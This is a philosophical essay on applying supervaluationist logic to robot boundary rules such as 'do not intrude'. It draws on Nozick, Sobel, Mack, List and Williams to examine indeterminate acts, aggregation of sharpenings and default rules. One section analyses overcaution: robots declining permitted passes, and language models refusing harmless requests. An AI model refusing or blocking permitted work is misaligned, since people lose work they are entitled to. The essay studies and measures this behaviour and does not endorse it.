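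### Acts without precedent

Clear cases can ensure that an act passes on every sharpening only if people have met something like that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia says to expect borderline cases among unfamiliar ones, because criteria remain undeveloped where nobody has needed a decision. Its example is John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "Same person" could mean "same body" or "same memories", and nobody has had to choose between them in ordinary life.

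Boundary rules have the same gap. Suppose a robot uses a camera to read a passer-by's pulse from tiny changes of colour in her face, and judges from it whether she is frightened of the robot. Taking a pulse used to mean holding somebody's wrist, so people who objected to the touch and people who objected to learning about the body could agree. They disagree about the camera. On one admissible sharpening, no boundary is crossed without contact, and on another, extracting facts about the inside of someone's body is a crossing. The list of clear cases cannot rule out either, since it contains no case on which they differ. Writing on boundaries has not settled the matter, and *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* leaves open whether a theory should track what leaks out of an agent as well as what gets in.

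Under the strict requirement, the robot therefore may not read the pulse without consent, however much good it would do. Some of this caution about new actions is welcome. Davidad also treats inputs outside normal operating conditions as suspect, and one would expect unforeseen harm from unprecedented ways of influencing people. But the requirement could greatly reduce the value of a very capable AI system, because much of that value might lie in doing things that nobody has done before.

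A new act is indeterminate only if it is new in a respect on which the sharpenings disagree. A new kind of drone flown over an empty desert crosses nobody's boundary on any sharpening, and a patient who understands a new treatment can consent to it. A new act can also be permitted because a familiar one is, as when a quieter machine replaces one that everybody accepts.

### Strict rights and trivial crossings

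Political philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a line around each person that encloses an area "in moral space". He asked why anyone should ever forbid crossings instead of allowing them as long as the crosser compensates the victim. Full compensation, as he defined it, leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had not happened.

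One of his answers was that someone who only has to pay full compensation keeps the whole benefit of an exchange that the two sides would otherwise have bargained over. Another was that allowing assaults for a price would frighten many people who were never attacked, and nobody would compensate them for their fear. Somebody who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think him lucky, but she would be anxious if a stranger told her he might break her arm next month and would pay her $2,000 if he did.

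Nozick then asked the opposite question, which matters more for the strict requirement: why not forbid every crossing without prior consent? He replied that if accidents were punishable, people could never be sure of avoiding punishment, whatever their intentions. Asking first may also be impossible or too expensive, for instance when an act is certain to affect someone but nobody knows whom. He thought that some acts that arouse no fear could go ahead with compensation afterwards, but admitted that he had no precise principle for identifying them.

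Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Because it sets no lower limit for harms that are certain, it has no obvious place to set one for harms that are only probable, such as a fixed value that the probability multiplied by the harm must not exceed. In a footnote, Nozick suggested that starting with a continuous scale and asking where to draw a line on it may almost guarantee that the line looks arbitrary. A better theory might use considerations from some other dimension to place the line, but he knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

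The same could be said of the radius in the robot's rule. Nothing makes 1.2 special, and a supervaluationist can admit this, because she lists several numbers and favours none of them. But the list has to end somewhere, so she has to explain what is special about its strictest number instead of what is special about the line. The natural-rights tradition seems to have no ground for leaving zero off the list.

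Pollution shows the consequences. Railton argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) that natural-rights theories, long associated with leaving business alone because they treat private property as sacred, "present a different face" when applied to pollution. Smoke settles on the land and in the lungs of people who never agreed to it. Nozick wrote that forbidding all polluting activities "would exclude too much", and proposed permitting those whose benefits exceed their costs, with the beneficiaries compensating those who bear the pollution. Warren, in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), concludes that Nozick's conception of rights was restricted, not absolute as his readers might assume.

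Sobel called this the problem of trivial infringements. In an example from a 2016 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a driver who pulls out of her driveway sends a few particles of exhaust into her neighbour's lungs. If the neighbour refuses to allow this, even when offered money, the driver may not use her car. According to the post, the problem is not unique to libertarians. Any rule that gives people strict control over their own bodies faces it, including a rule for robots.

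Sobel (2015), in *The Point of Self-Ownership*, compares two solutions. He suggests that an infringement that does N harm to its victim should be permissible only if it is needed to produce at least 25N of benefit for others. This would allow useful industry that pollutes a little. It would also let someone borrow a stranger's tennis racket to fight off a deadly attacker, but not to try it out. However, the individual would no longer be inviolable, since others could use what is hers whenever they gained enough from it. Sobel openly accepts this, and says he does not believe the view and leans towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

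Eric Mack offers the other solution, which Sobel quotes at length. Mack argues that rights exist so that each individual can live "his own life in his own chosen way". A set of rights that forbade people to kick up dust would restrict them so much that it defeated this purpose. So a reasonable account of where the boundaries lie must leave "elbow room" by not counting minor intrusions as crossings. Another post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018) similarly concludes that rights must be compatible with "minor, unintended, and unavoidable intrusions".

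Sobel's proposal still counts the exhaust as a crossing but changes the rule to permit some crossings. Mack's instead changes what counts as a crossing under the existing rule, which amounts to declaring some sharpenings inadmissible.

Mack also answers a puzzle about intention that Sobel credits to Railton. Libertarians want to forbid the deliberate theft of a pin but allow a few unintended particles of smoke, yet it is hard to see how intending something could make it wrong if the thing itself is not. Mack replies that the two prohibitions differ in how much they restrict freedom. People can live full lives without ever deliberately crossing a boundary in a trivial way, but they could hardly move without doing so as a side effect. For the robot, this would justify treating a pass at 0.9 metres differently from spending the same two seconds photographing someone's face.

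Sobel's main objection is that elbow room must have a particular size, and people differ about the best one. An asthmatic and an industrialist may both prefer some pollution to a world in which nobody may move, and still disagree about every actual limit. Whichever limit society adopts, some people will be less free than under another limit so that others can be freer. Sobel imagines creatures that live on sunlight, never move and spend their time thinking about chess. Dust harms them slightly and permission to raise it does them no good, so nobody can justify the arrangement to them as being to their advantage. Mack would leave the exact trade-off to the courts, but Sobel thinks a court would still sacrifice some people's freedom for the sake of others'.

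Sobel also suspects that the argument is circular. Mack says that a woman refused another person's spare kidney has not been prevented from living as she chooses. Sobel thinks this is plausible only if one already assumes that she has no right to other people's bodies, which is the kind of fact that the account of what rights are for was supposed to explain.

According to an article from the Mises Institute, the philosopher Nicola Mulkeen is another critic of leaving trivial harms out of account. In the first of her two objections, she asks where it leads if the value of an act can outweigh a minor crossing. That is a fair question about Sobel's ratio. It applies less to Mack's proposal, because on his view there is no crossing to outweigh.

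### Listing ordinary acts as clearly permitted

The best defence of the strict requirement uses Mack's idea without his theory of rights. The designer includes clearly permitted ordinary acts in the list of clear cases, such as saying good morning, breathing in a lift and walking past someone at a normal distance. Any sharpening that forbids one of these acts is then inadmissible, so they remain super-permitted however many sharpenings anyone adds later.

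In the pavement example, suppose the designer lists a pass at 0.9 metres for two seconds as permitted. Two of the original 12 sharpenings, (1.0, 1) and (1.2, 1), forbid that pass, so the designer discards them. This doesn't require the debatable link between wide radii and long allowances. The remaining ten also permit any pass that is shorter and no closer.

Everyday acts, such as saying good morning, pass the test only because they are on the list of clear cases. A critic might call this cheating, but it does no harm, because "admissible" always meant respecting the clear cases and nobody needed a test to learn that these acts are permitted. I think this defence answers the charge that the strict requirement forbids ordinary life, though it leaves several other questions unanswered.

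How clearly an action on the list is permitted depends on how it is described. Saying good morning is clearly permitted on a doorstep at nine o'clock, but less clearly through a letterbox at four in the morning. An entry that just says "saying good morning" protects both. A fuller description avoids this, but protects little beyond the case described.

The entries also cover acts one at a time, but the effects of acts add up. If a company's robots pass the same flower stall once a minute for eight hours, each spending two seconds at 0.9 metres, the flower seller has a robot within a metre of her for 16 minutes a day, over 480 visits. Every visit is super-permitted. Nozick noticed this pattern in risky acts that nobody fears individually, and thought it needlessly harsh to ban each of them when only the total did harm. Sobel points out that any limit per act gives people a reason to divide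 their acts, for instance by restarting a polluting generator every half hour. He suggests a yearly allowance instead. For the robots, the allowance would have to be per person and shared by the whole fleet.

A robot company would also like "waiting outside a customer's door" to be a clear case, which is another reason to publish the list.

The corridor is the hardest case. Mack's postulate and the list of clear cases both apply to sharpenings one at a time. Each of the four linked sharpenings leaves the robot something it may do and classifies the ordinary cases correctly, so neither test gives a reason to remove any of them. The problem arises only when the four are taken together. A designer could require the set as a whole to leave some option super-permitted in every situation. To meet that requirement in the corridor, she would have to delete either the two sharpenings that forbid waiting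 or the two that forbid driving past, and the meaning of "intrude" doesn't determine which. Having written the rule, she may be entitled to settle a borderline case this way, but the new permission would then come from her authority and not from agreement among the sharpenings.

Nor can a list of familiar acts help with unfamiliar ones. The pulse-reading camera remains indeterminate until someone decides about it.

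### Measuring overcaution

The frequency of paralysis is simpler to measure. One can sample situations, list every option the agent had in each, and count the situations in which no option was super-permitted. This requires the list of sharpenings but no further judgment about right and wrong.

When the robot declines an indeterminate act, the rule as it stands neither permits nor forbids the act, so it can't be used to judge whether the refusal was a mistake. An error rate for overcaution therefore requires someone to rule on these cases afterwards, whether the person affected, a court or a panel of interpreters.

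Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot meets 1,000 people and declines to pass 200 of them. A panel that does not know what the robot did then rules on all 1,000 passes.

| | Panel permits | Panel forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot declined | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Robot went ahead | 790 | 10 | 800 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The robot needlessly declined 90 of the 880 passes that the panel permits, or about 10%. Those 90 were 45% of its 200 refusals. A company that wants its robot to look bold will publish the first percentage. The robot also made ten passes that the panel forbids. They were super-permitted on the robot's list, so unless the panel or a sensor was wrong, the list lacks a sharpening.

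Once the panel permits a borderline pass, the sharpenings that forbade it are no longer admissible, so the robot is judged by a rule that did not exist when it stopped. Calling its refusal "needless" can then only mean that the refusal was unnecessary in light of the panel's decision, not that the robot misapplied the rule it had.

Refused acts are also hard to study in practice because the people affected usually never find out, whereas someone the robot annoyed may complain. A panel would have to judge acts that never happened, working from descriptions or recordings. Researchers could instead let the robot act in a random sample of indeterminate cases and ask people how they felt, but this would expose those people to the acts the requirement is meant to prevent.

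Developers of language models count needless refusals more simply. They write harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a program that has stopped responding, and record how many the model refuses. For an agent that works on somebody's computer, one can count how often it asks permission and how often the user agrees. Such counts do not measure the boundary test. The developers choose requests they are sure are harmless, so the strict requirement would have allowed an answer, and a refusal is an error on a clear case. A refusal also does not show that the model compared several readings of a rule, since it may have reacted to the word "kill". If a user always agrees, the questions may have been needless, or the user may have stopped reading them.

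A fair measurement of the test would need borderline cases, a published list of sharpenings and a later ruling on each case. It would also have to report both refusals and crossings, because a designer can always reduce refusals by allowing more crossings, for example by no longer requiring all the sharpenings to agree.

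## Requiring less than agreement of all sharpenings

A designer with a long list of sharpenings could let a robot act more often by permitting acts that a few of the sharpenings forbid. In the earlier model, where each of 100 sharpenings independently permits a harmless act with probability 0.99, only 37% of harmless acts pass all 100, but more than 99.9% pass at least 95. Requiring only 95 would also prevent one contrived sharpening, such as a version that changes on Tuesdays, from blocking an act by itself. However, this weaker requirement causes problems when the robot has to combine several verdicts.

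### Why only unanimity meets the five conditions

According to a theorem by List and colleagues, only supervaluationism meets a set of five conditions, three of which matter most here. The second condition requires a method to accept whatever follows from the sentences it accepts. The fourth requires it to judge each sentence only by which sharpenings make it true. The fifth requires that every sharpening affect the result in some possible case.

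The proof starts from the fourth condition. If a method's acceptance of a sentence depends only on which sharpenings make it true, the method can be described by listing the sets of sharpenings that are enough for acceptance. List and colleagues call these sets winning coalitions. Under majority rule with three sharpenings, for example, any two form a winning coalition. A set that is enough for one sentence must be enough for every other, because "and" and "not" link the sentences and the method has to accept whatever follows from those it accepts. A winning coalition stays winning when sharpenings are added.

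If two sets of sharpenings are each enough for the method to accept a sentence, their overlap must be enough too. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are enough together, and so are s₂ and s₃. Let A be a sentence true only on s₁ and s₂, and B a sentence true only on s₂ and s₃. The method accepts both, so it has to accept "A and B", which is true only on s₂. Hence s₂ is enough by itself. Majority rule over these three sharpenings fails because s₁ and s₃ are also enough together, and neither is s₂. The method would have to accept a sentence that is false on every sharpening.

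If the list of sharpenings is finite, the overlap of all the coalitions is the smallest coalition. The method then accepts a sentence exactly when every sharpening in that coalition makes it true. A sharpening outside it could never affect whether a sentence is accepted, so by the fifth condition the smallest coalition must be the whole list.

The theorem also holds for infinite lists, such as one with every radius between 0.5 and 1.2 metres. Without the fifth condition, an infinite list would allow a method that accepts whatever is true on all but finitely many sharpenings. This method could disregard a few contrived sharpenings, but no single sharpening, even a sensible one, could ever change a verdict.

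### Ignoring some sharpenings, or all but one

If a designer drops the fifth condition, the smallest coalition may be only part of a finite list of sharpenings. Its members still have to agree, but the other sharpenings make no difference. List and colleagues consider this one of the least interesting ways out because it is much like supervaluationism on a shorter list. It could also mislead people. If a company published all 12 pavement sharpenings while its robots consulted only the four linked ones, a reader would wrongly believe that (1.2, 1) still affected the robots' decisions. If there are good grounds for ignoring a sharpening, it should be removed from the published list, so that people can ask whoever controls the list for the reason.

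A programmer might also want a yes or no for every sentence. With two or more sharpenings, no method can give this and meet all five conditions. If the fifth is dropped and the list of sharpenings is finite, the only methods left are those in which one sharpening decides every sentence. If the smallest coalition had two members, some sentence would be true on one and false on the other, so the method would accept neither that sentence nor its negation.

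List and colleagues point out that epistemicism, which posits one hidden limit, has this structure. Their theorem likewise establishes that some sharpening decides, but not which one. An epistemicist can leave the limit unknown, but a programmer has to give the robot a particular radius.

### Majorities and plans with two steps

Majority rule gives every sharpening some influence but violates the second condition, because it can reject a sentence that follows from others it accepts. List and colleagues show this with a pattern of three perspectives, which three of the linked sharpenings reproduce. Suppose a robot makes a delivery in two steps. It first spends two seconds 0.6 metres from a man, and later four seconds 0.9 metres from a woman. Neither has consented.

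| Sharpening | Step one is permitted | Step two is permitted | Both steps are permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 5) | true | true | true |
| (1.0, 3) | true | false | false |
| (0.8, 1) | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Unanimity | neither | neither | neither |

The robot makes the delivery if it checks one step at a time, but stays at the depot if it checks the delivery as a whole. It follows the majority in both cases, and the three majority verdicts cannot all be true.

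One could take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers bind later ones. This prevents contradictions, but *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List 2007) shows that the outcome can depend on the order. In its example, a three-member government has to decide whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether action is right if and only if the country has them. If the government settles the question of fact before the question of action, it concludes that it should not act. In the reverse order, it concludes that the country has the weapons.

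The same thing happens to the robot. If it considers the two steps first, it permits the whole delivery. If it first rules that the steps are not both permitted and then permits step one, it has to forbid step two. If it permits step two after that ruling instead, it has to forbid step one. Whoever sets the order can get any of the three results. If the sharpenings come from a panel, a member may also be able to get the result she wants by misreporting her own reading. Under unanimity, the order makes no difference.

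### How large a share prevents contradictions

Requiring a sentence to be true on more than some share of the sharpenings, set above a half, can prevent contradictions. How high the share must be depends on how many sentences it can take to make a contradiction. For example, "step one is permitted", "step two is permitted" and "the steps are not both permitted" can't all be true, although any two of them can. List and colleagues define k as the size of the largest set of sentences that is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent when any one sentence is removed. If a sentence is accepted only when it is true on more than (k − 1)/k of the sharpenings, the accepted sentences never contradict each other.

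For the two-step delivery k is 3, so a sentence must be true on more than two thirds of the sharpenings. If three sentences meet this threshold, each is false on less than one third of the sharpenings, so the sharpenings that make at least one of them false cannot make up the whole list. At least one sharpening therefore makes all three sentences true, which is impossible for an inconsistent set. In the table, each of the three conflicting sentences is true on exactly two of the three sharpenings, so none meets the threshold.

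A third step raises k to 4. Suppose (0.5, 1) is back on the list and the robot also parks 1.1 metres from somebody for ten minutes. Each of the three steps is now permitted on three of the four sharpenings, and the delivery as a whole contains an intrusion on three of the four, so requiring three quarters of the sharpenings to agree is again just too little. For a delivery with 50 encounters, the required share has to exceed 50/51, about 98%. On a list of 12 sharpenings, a plan with 11 steps already needs all 12 to agree.

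These figures are for a robot that asks only about single steps and the whole plan. If it may ask about any combination of steps, k is already 4 for two steps.

Consistent verdicts can still leave out something that follows from them. Requiring three of the four linked sharpenings to agree prevents contradictions about the two-step delivery. Each step is permitted on three of the four, but the two together are permitted on only two. The robot therefore has no verdict on the delivery, and if it acts on its verdicts about the steps, it will make the delivery anyway. Dietrich and List prove that any fixed share below 100% has this defect whenever k is more than 2. A designer who lowers the share has to make the robot judge whole plans, as does a designer who blocks only super-forbidden acts.

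### When the sharpenings line up on one scale

Majority rule is safe if the sharpenings can be ordered so that, for every sentence, those that make it true are all on one side. The two-sharpening shortcut relies on the same condition. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, explain that with an odd number of sharpenings, the majority verdicts are then those of the middle one. Any group that starts from one end and includes more than half the list must include the middle.

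A boundary predicate comes close to meeting this condition when only one threshold is open. If the allowance is fixed at one second and the radius is 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0 metres, the majority verdict on any encounter is the verdict at 0.8. The same holds for plans with several steps, because "every step is permitted" can only change from true to false as the radius grows. With two open thresholds, the majority verdict is still that of the middle sharpening if the thresholds become stricter together, as in (0.5, 5), (0.8, 3) and (1.2, 1). The robot's linked sharpenings are not ordered by strictness in this way, and majority rule has already produced a contradiction on three of them.

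Even with a single threshold, some questions fail the condition, because it covers every sentence, including compound ones such as "two seconds at 0.6 metres is an intrusion, but two seconds at 0.9 metres is not". With the allowance at one second, this sentence is true at a radius of 0.8 metres and false at 0.5 and 1.0, so it loses by two to one, although each half of it wins by two to one. The robot could avoid the conflict by asking only which acts are permitted. It could also answer every question from the middle radius, but then one sharpening would again decide everything.

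Dietrich and List interpret the condition as a kind of agreement about what is in dispute. People may want different amounts of space while accepting that distance is the only issue. On a real pavement, one person may mind how close the robot comes and another how long it stays, in which case they are not disagreeing along a single scale.

Majority rule is also safe without a scale, according to List and colleagues, if every smallest inconsistent set contains two sentences that no sharpening makes true together. Ruth and Omar's hedge is an example. No sharpening permits the robot to both trim and spray it, since one owner has agreed only to trimming and the other only to spraying. Any two majorities share at least one sharpening, so "trimming is permitted" and "spraying is permitted" cannot both have a majority.

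### Counting the sharpenings

Quotas in List and colleagues' paper are fractions of a head count. That suits a committee, which has a definite number of members, but the number of sharpenings depends on how finely a designer divides the possibilities. Passing someone at 0.9 metres for two seconds is permitted on ten of the original 12 sharpenings, or 83%. Adding radii of 0.95 and 1.1 metres and allowances of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds makes 30 sharpenings. The pass is an intrusion on 12 of these, which combine four of the six radii with three of the five allowances, and is permitted on the other 18. Its share has dropped to 60%, below two thirds, without any new evidence about how people feel when a robot passes them.

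Only one of the added values, the half-second allowance, lies outside the old ranges, and replacing it with 1.75 seconds gives the same count. A company that wanted a higher figure could instead add radii of 0.6 and 0.7 metres and allowances of 3.5 and 4 seconds, and the pass would then be permitted on 28 of 30 sharpenings. If all sharpenings must agree, the pass is indeterminate on every one of these lists.

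In the corridor example, a majority rule makes the robot's action depend on which sharpening the designer adds. Driving past the woman and waiting beside her are each permitted on two of the four linked sharpenings, so they tie. If the designer adds (0.6, 1), waiting wins by three to two, and if she adds (1.1, 3), driving past wins. Each addition is a near copy of a sharpening already on the list. Even (0.5, 1), which a test for super-permission can skip, affects a majority count.

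Weights might replace a count of sharpenings, and they are necessary when the radius can take any value in a range, because there are then infinitely many sharpenings. Choosing the weights is difficult because, as with random sampling, giving equal weight to every radius produces a different share from giving equal weight to every area of personal space.

A survey could give the weights a clear meaning, as the proportions of competent speakers who use "intrude" in each way. The limit of (k − 1)/k would still prevent contradictions, since the argument for it needs only that the weights add up to 100%. But a survey measures how common a reading is, while the test checks whether the meaning of the rule leaves that reading open. If a sixth of people would count a two-second pass at 0.9 metres as an intrusion, and they understand the word as well as everyone else, then a two-thirds rule allows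 the robot to do to them what their reading of the rule forbids. Somebody may decide that deliveries justify this, but that decision needs a defence that doesn't rest on the meaning of "intrude".

### Permitted if any sharpening permits

Subvaluationism is the opposite extreme from requiring every sharpening to agree. It counts a statement as true if at least one sharpening makes it true and false if at least one makes it false, so a borderline statement is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hegel the view's spiritual father and gives the example of a shopper in a revolving door, who is both inside the building and outside it. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so subvaluationists need a "paraconsistent" logic, which blocks that inference.

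List and colleagues prove a matching theorem for subvaluationism. They keep four of the five conditions and replace the one about consequences with its mirror image, under which a method must not accept a sentence that would have to be false if all the sentences the method doesn't accept were false. Subvaluationism is the only method that meets the new set.

According to the Encyclopedia, formal considerations favor neither supervaluationism nor subvaluationism as a theory of vagueness. It also cites experiments suggesting that people call borderline cases "both" as readily as "neither". Odrowąż-Sypniewska, in *Heaps and Gluts*, argues that subvaluationism has all the main shortcomings of supervaluationism. She also finds its answer to the sorites paradox unsatisfactory. The paradox is how a heap of sand can ever stop being a heap if removing one grain never makes the difference.

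If permission on one admissible sharpening is enough, a robot that does whatever counts as permitted may stop 30 centimetres from a child's face for four seconds, because that is permitted on (1.2, 5). It may also park beside the man at the bus stop for ten minutes. In practice, this policy blocks only what is super-forbidden, so adding a single lenient sharpening can permit new acts.

Such permissions cannot always be combined either. The robot may trim Ruth and Omar's hedge and may also spray it, although doing both breaks the rule on every sharpening. This failure differs only in degree from the one under majority rule, where most sharpenings, rather than all, could forbid a plan made of permitted steps.

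Subvaluationists also count each of these indeterminate acts as forbidden, because at least one sharpening forbids it. A subvaluationist can therefore build a robot that avoids every act that counts as forbidden. This robot meets the strict requirement exactly, since every sharpening permits an act that none forbids. How cautious a robot is depends on whether its designer tells it to avoid whatever counts as forbidden or allows it to do whatever counts as permitted.

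## Choosing what to do when the verdict is indeterminate

A robot that gets an indeterminate verdict on whether it may pass someone must still either pass or stay where it is, so its designer needs a further rule for choosing between them. The simplest rules treat all indeterminate acts alike. The strict requirement forbids them all, while a rule that blocks only super-forbidden acts permits them all.

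### Writing the default into the rule

The wording of a rule can favour one default over the other. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) compares three constraints on someone who has made a promise. One forbids breaking it, another forbids making it true that one has broken it, and a third requires making true whatever one promised. The constraints are equivalent if every statement is either true or false, but not if borderline statements are neither. When it is borderline whether someone has kept a promise, it is neither true that she broke it nor true that she kept it, so she satisfies the second constraint but not the third.

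How a boundary rule treats indeterminate acts likewise depends on its wording. If truth means supertruth, "never do what is truly a crossing" allows every indeterminate act, while "do only what is truly not a crossing" forbids them all. Williams calls this kind of move an evasion, because it gives a definite answer about what to do but leaves the predicate vague.

The evasion has limits because "admissible" may itself be vague, in which case some acts will lie on the border between super-permitted and indeterminate. The more cautious wording is also useless in the corridor, where no option is super-permitted. Williams notes in discussing moral dilemmas that someone can follow the advice "do either" but not "do neither".

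When it is indeterminate whether a robot's pass is an intrusion, the reason for caution has to be something already known, such as the fact that some competent speakers would call it one. It is often wrong to risk doing something wrong, but this principle does not extend to acts that are indeterminately wrong, because there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about. A hunter who fires at a rustling bush may discover that he has shot a man, whereas a robot that makes a borderline pass has nothing further to discover.

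### How the law deals with unclear cases

Under the rule of lenity, an American court that cannot resolve an unclear criminal statute by other means reads it in the defendant's favour. This resembles blocking only what is super-forbidden, but the reasons for lenity do not carry over to robots. Lenity protects a defendant against a state that wrote the law, owed him fair warning and can imprison him. On the pavement, the company wrote the robot's rule and the passer-by is exposed to it, so the same concern would give her the benefit of the doubt. Lenity also governs punishment after the event, whereas the robot must decide beforehand, when even a lawyer who expects an acquittal may advise her client to avoid borderline conduct.

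The void-for-vagueness doctrine is more drastic, because a court can use it to strike down the whole law. If the company dropped "do not intrude" because the words were vague, people would also lose protection in the clear cases.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that vague words must leave gaps in the law. In *Is There Really No Right Answer in Hard Cases?* (1985), he imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and a contract signed on a Sunday. The word may not settle whether that contract is sacrilegious, but the law also contains principles for reading vague words. If one of them limits such a statute to undisputed cases, the contract is valid and the case has a right answer. A principle that fills gaps this way is a closure principle.

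A designer can adopt a principle that limits a boundary rule to its undisputed core. A principle that extended the rule to everything it arguably covers would also settle every indeterminate case, but with the opposite verdict. The meaning of "intrude" doesn't determine which principle to adopt, so a designer needs other grounds for choosing between them. The limits of the "undisputed core" may also be disputed.

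A designer can also make the prohibition absolute for flagrant crossings and leave unclear ones to judgment. Williams mentions possible structural rules that weigh borderline prohibitions against good outcomes. A robot carrying a defibrillator could then make a borderline pass that a robot carrying a pizza could not. This seems sensible for otherwise absolute prohibitions, but a robot that does its own weighing may be biased toward finishing its delivery.

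### Leaving the question open

Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, rejects the assumption behind both defaults, that a theory of choice must classify every act as permissible or impermissible. Her theory is for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by a single probability function, so it represents them with a set of functions. It gives the same three verdicts as the boundary test, with functions in place of sharpenings. If some functions permit an act and others don't, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. On the corresponding view of boundaries, there is no answer to whether the robot may make a borderline pass.

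This accurately reflects the sharpenings, but it does not help the agent. Williams objects that it leads back to the original problem, in which it is indeterminate what one ought to do. A defender could say that a theory of permission need not provide instructions, and that an agent may choose on other grounds when the theory does not settle what is permitted. The designer then has to supply those grounds.

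### Alpha and the Cabinet

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, tries to explain how someone could reasonably choose when a fact that matters to the choice is indeterminate. He borrows a thought experiment from Peter van Inwagen. A man named Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet, and somebody named Omega comes out. The machine disrupts Alpha's life just enough to make it indeterminate whether he is Omega. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha gives up about a hundred now. Alpha cares only about himself. If he will be Omega, he should invest, and if he won't, he should spend the money on a last party.

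Williams assigns −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to the extra years, +100 to the riches and +10 to the party.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine works by chance and gives Alpha even odds of survival, investing has an expected value of 0 and rejecting has an expected value of −40, so he should invest. In the original case he has no odds to use, because he knows every underlying fact and those facts don't settle whether he is Omega.

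Williams considers how Alpha might behave if he faced the offer many times with his memory wiped in between. He could always invest, always reject, or invest only when the prize exceeds some threshold. He could also be inconstant, sometimes investing and sometimes rejecting the same offer.

The argument against the constant policies is relevant to the two defaults. If personal identity is what matters in survival, Alpha should take Omega's welfare into account exactly when he is Omega. Someone who always rejects the offer, however large the prize, treats Omega as another person, so his indeterminate survival amounts to death, whereas always investing makes it amount to ordinary survival. Williams thinks a threshold makes the most sense for people who believe that truth comes in degrees.

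By the same reasoning, a robot that declines every borderline pass treats all of them as intrusions. But its designer can reply that the robot avoids intrusions because the rule forbids them, and avoids borderline passes as a precaution, which it would drop for a good enough reason. Williams himself warns against assuming that what suits personal identity suits every kind of indeterminacy.

### Caprice and Randomize

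Each sharpening of "Alpha is Omega" recommends one choice. Under the rule called Caprice, a name Williams takes from Brian Weatherson, an act is permissible if at least one sharpening recommends it, so Alpha may invest or reject. But Caprice also lets him follow the same sharpening every time. Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, under which the chance of choosing an act equals the share of sharpenings that recommend it.

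On the pavement, being 0.6 metres from somebody for four seconds is permitted on half of the original 12 sharpenings, so a robot that followed Randomize would do it half the time. For a two-second pass at 0.9 metres, the chance would be five in six. Adding near copies of sharpenings already on the list changes these chances, and the same weakness undermines quota rules. Passers-by also can't adjust to a robot that keeps its distance only some of the time, as they could if it always did.

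### Why Williams rejects compromise

Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, and a hospital can give an expensive treatment, a cheap, mediocre one, or none. Williams gives no figures for this example, so the values below are invented.

| | Patient alive | Patient dead | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Cheap treatment | 50 | −10 | 20 |
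| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, and thought the odds even, the cheap treatment would be best. It does nearly as much good as the expensive one if he is alive and wastes little if he isn't. But if it is indeterminate whether he is alive, the expensive treatment is best on one sharpening and no treatment is best on the other. The cheap treatment is best on neither, so on Williams's account it is forbidden, and the doctors have to choose between the expensive treatment and none.

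Hedging protects people against facts that may turn out badly, but here there is no unknown fact to hedge against. This is a reason to doubt that the doctors should average, but it doesn't show that the cheap treatment is wrong. A boundary rule gives some support to the ban on compromise, because a compromise that every sharpening forbids is certainly a breach, while each alternative may be permitted. That support weakens when some breaches are more serious than others. If the certain breach were a touch on the sleeve, and the alternatives were assaults on the readings that forbid them, most people would choose the touch.

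### Choices made one after another

Rules that let an agent follow any sharpening can permit a bad sequence of choices. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against imprecise beliefs using two bets on a hypothesis H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

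Suppose an agent's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Refusing bet A makes sense only if the probability is above 0.6, and refusing bet B only if it is below 0.4. Each refusal is therefore reasonable on some of the agent's probability functions, so a rule like Caprice allows both. But refusing both gives up a certain $5, which none of those functions recommends. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has sharp probabilities. The corresponding advice to a robot's designer would be to keep only one sharpening.

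Alpha can lose money in a similar way. If he invests, the broker later offers to return half of the money on condition that Omega gets nothing. Accepting is worth +5 if Alpha is Omega and −95 if he isn't, against +100 and −100 for refusing, so the better choice again depends on the sharpening. But on either sharpening, investing and then accepting the refund leaves Alpha 5 points worse off than rejecting the first offer. If he randomised independently each time at even odds, he would do this a quarter of the time.

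Williams prevents it by tracking which sharpenings remain. Each time the agent acts, the sharpenings that would not have permitted the act are eliminated, and later choices must be permissible on at least one of the rest. Once Alpha has invested, the only sharpening left is the one on which he is Omega, and on that sharpening he should refuse the refund.

This would help the robot with Ruth and Omar's hedge. Trimming is permitted only if the hedge is Ruth's, so after trimming it on Monday, the robot would count the hedge as hers and could not spray it on Tuesday. Such a score has to cover every robot the company sends, or a second one could arrive with the full list and spray.

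The score also makes an arbitrary first choice restrict everything the agent does later. If the robot's first borderline act were permitted only on (1.2, 5), that sharpening alone would determine what it could do afterwards, including how close it could come to a child. The earlier ruling about the bus stop had the same effect, but a court made that ruling after hearing the case.

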